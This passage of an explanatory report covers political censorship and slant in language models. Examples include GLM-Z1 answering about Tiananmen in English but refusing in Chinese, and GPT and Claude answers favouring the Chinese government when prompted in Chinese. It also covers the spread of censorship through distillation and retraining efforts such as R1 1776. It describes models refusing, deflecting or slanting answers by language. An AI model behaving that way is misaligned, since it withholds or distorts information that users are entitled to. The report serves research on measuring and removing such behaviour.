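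*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One of them, Zhipu AI's GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, including questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In Chinese, it refused questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The most likely cause is tuning that took effect mainly in Chinese. Training text is a poor explanation, because the model had evidently learned the facts.

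The same paper separates political censorship from ordinary safety training by varying how provocative a question is. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the questions became more provocative, as one would expect from safety training. The Chinese models refused even the plain question of what happened at Tiananmen Square. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes a related test that removes the political content from a request, either by rewriting the prompt or by erasing political concepts from the model's internal activations. If the model then refuses less often, the political content probably caused some of the refusals. But rewriting can also remove something harmful from a request, so a drop in refusals does not prove censorship.

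Pan and Xu compared the full set of questions with 30 less sensitive ones, on subjects that people in China can discuss or look up. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap between Chinese and American models was smaller. A general lack of skill or computing power would have caused problems on both sets, so the difference suggests political restrictions. It doesn't show which part of the training produced them.

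DeepSeek built R1 and R1-0528 on the same pretrained model, so the slogans that became more common in R1-0528 probably come from later training. The evidence that the law affects the models' answers is weaker. ChatGLM, which dates from before China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023, refused much less than the later Chinese models, but it also came from a more academic project. Pan and Xu stress that their study cannot show that regulation caused the censorship.

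### American, European and Gulf models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese, although neither company has to train its models to satisfy Chinese censors. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, then had nine research assistants compare the answers after they had been translated into the same language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. On questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance.

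A model judge compared the answers of four American models in the same way:

| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The effect was stronger in the larger model of each family. Questions that users had asked about Xi Jinping or the CCP gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on the researchers' wording. The percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, even if only slightly. They do not mean that Claude Opus repeats propaganda in 88 percent of its answers, and they cannot be compared with CAISI's scores.

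GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, but its answers in Waight and colleagues' test were usually more favourable in Chinese. Biased training text can therefore slant a model's answers without making it refuse. The Chinese models' high refusal rates probably come mostly from tuning.

This kind of slant also appears outside China. Waight and colleagues tested models with questions about 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's media, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the national language rather than in English. This is only a correlation, but it matches the experiment with Llama. Vietnam is one of the 37, so a developer that adds Vietnamese web text to a model, even an American one, could also add some of this slant.

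Refusals also vary by language in models developed outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. France's Mistral refused most often in Arabic, as did Qwen and DeepSeek. The study sometimes counted answers that claimed no knowledge of the person as refusals, so some of these refusals may reflect a real lack of knowledge.

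*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how models rate political figures and found that differences in ratings by developer region largely match differences by language. The effects of region and language are hard to separate because a developer's region affects the main language, the training text and the local rules.

The clearest Gulf example is Jais 2, whose safety system prompt includes a requirement for political neutrality only in its Arabic version. A service that uses both versions would probably give Arabic speakers vaguer political answers than English speakers. Anyone running Jais 2 can edit the prompt, so this difference is easy to change, unlike a slant in the weights.

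### What derivatives keep

Pan and Xu warn that companies building applications on Chinese models could unintentionally spread the models' censorship. This censorship can affect subjects that seem unrelated to politics. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Evidence is mixed on whether models distilled from Chinese models keep their censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". By contrast, Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, describes research in which a model trained only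 on a Chinese model's answers inherited some of its silence on sensitive subjects.

Both results are plausible, because a distilled model learns from whichever answers its developer collects. Training on answers about mathematics and code is unlikely to change what the model says about Uyghurs, but if the collected answers include evasive political ones, the model can learn to evade too. A fine-tuned model, such as the SEA-LION version built on Qwen, keeps any political tuning from its base model that later training doesn't change.

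### Attempts to train it out

The best-known attempt to remove this censorship is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity trained DeepSeek R1 further on about 40,000 prompts in several languages so that it would answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. The company tested the model on more than 1,000 questions, also in several languages, and reported that it no longer avoided these subjects and reasoned as well as before. Testing in several languages was the right choice, but a single overall score can hide a failure in one of them.

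Testing only in English would reveal little about whether retraining had removed a model's censorship. GLM-Z1 answered every sensitive question in English before anyone tried to remove its censorship, so a developer who retrained it and checked only the English answers could report complete success even if the retraining had done nothing. Testers also have to check answers for slogans and missing facts, because a model can stop refusing and start deflecting.

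The remedy depends on the cause. GLM-Z1 already contains the facts about what happened at Tiananmen Square, so a developer mainly has to train it to give the same answer in Chinese. A model that lacks the facts has to be trained on new text that contains them. Slant from state media is harder to remove, because excluding government websites from the training data is not enough. Only 12 percent of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies and quotations elsewhere on the web.

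Retraining also replaces one developer's choice of answers with another's. Perplexity named its model after the year of American independence, and a government in Asia or the Gulf may not want an American company to decide what a neutral answer is. Because the weights are public, that government can retrain the model on its own examples. Pan and Xu have published all 145 of their questions, so a team could translate them and test both the base model and the retrained version in each supported language. The team would have to write new questions about its own country's politics.
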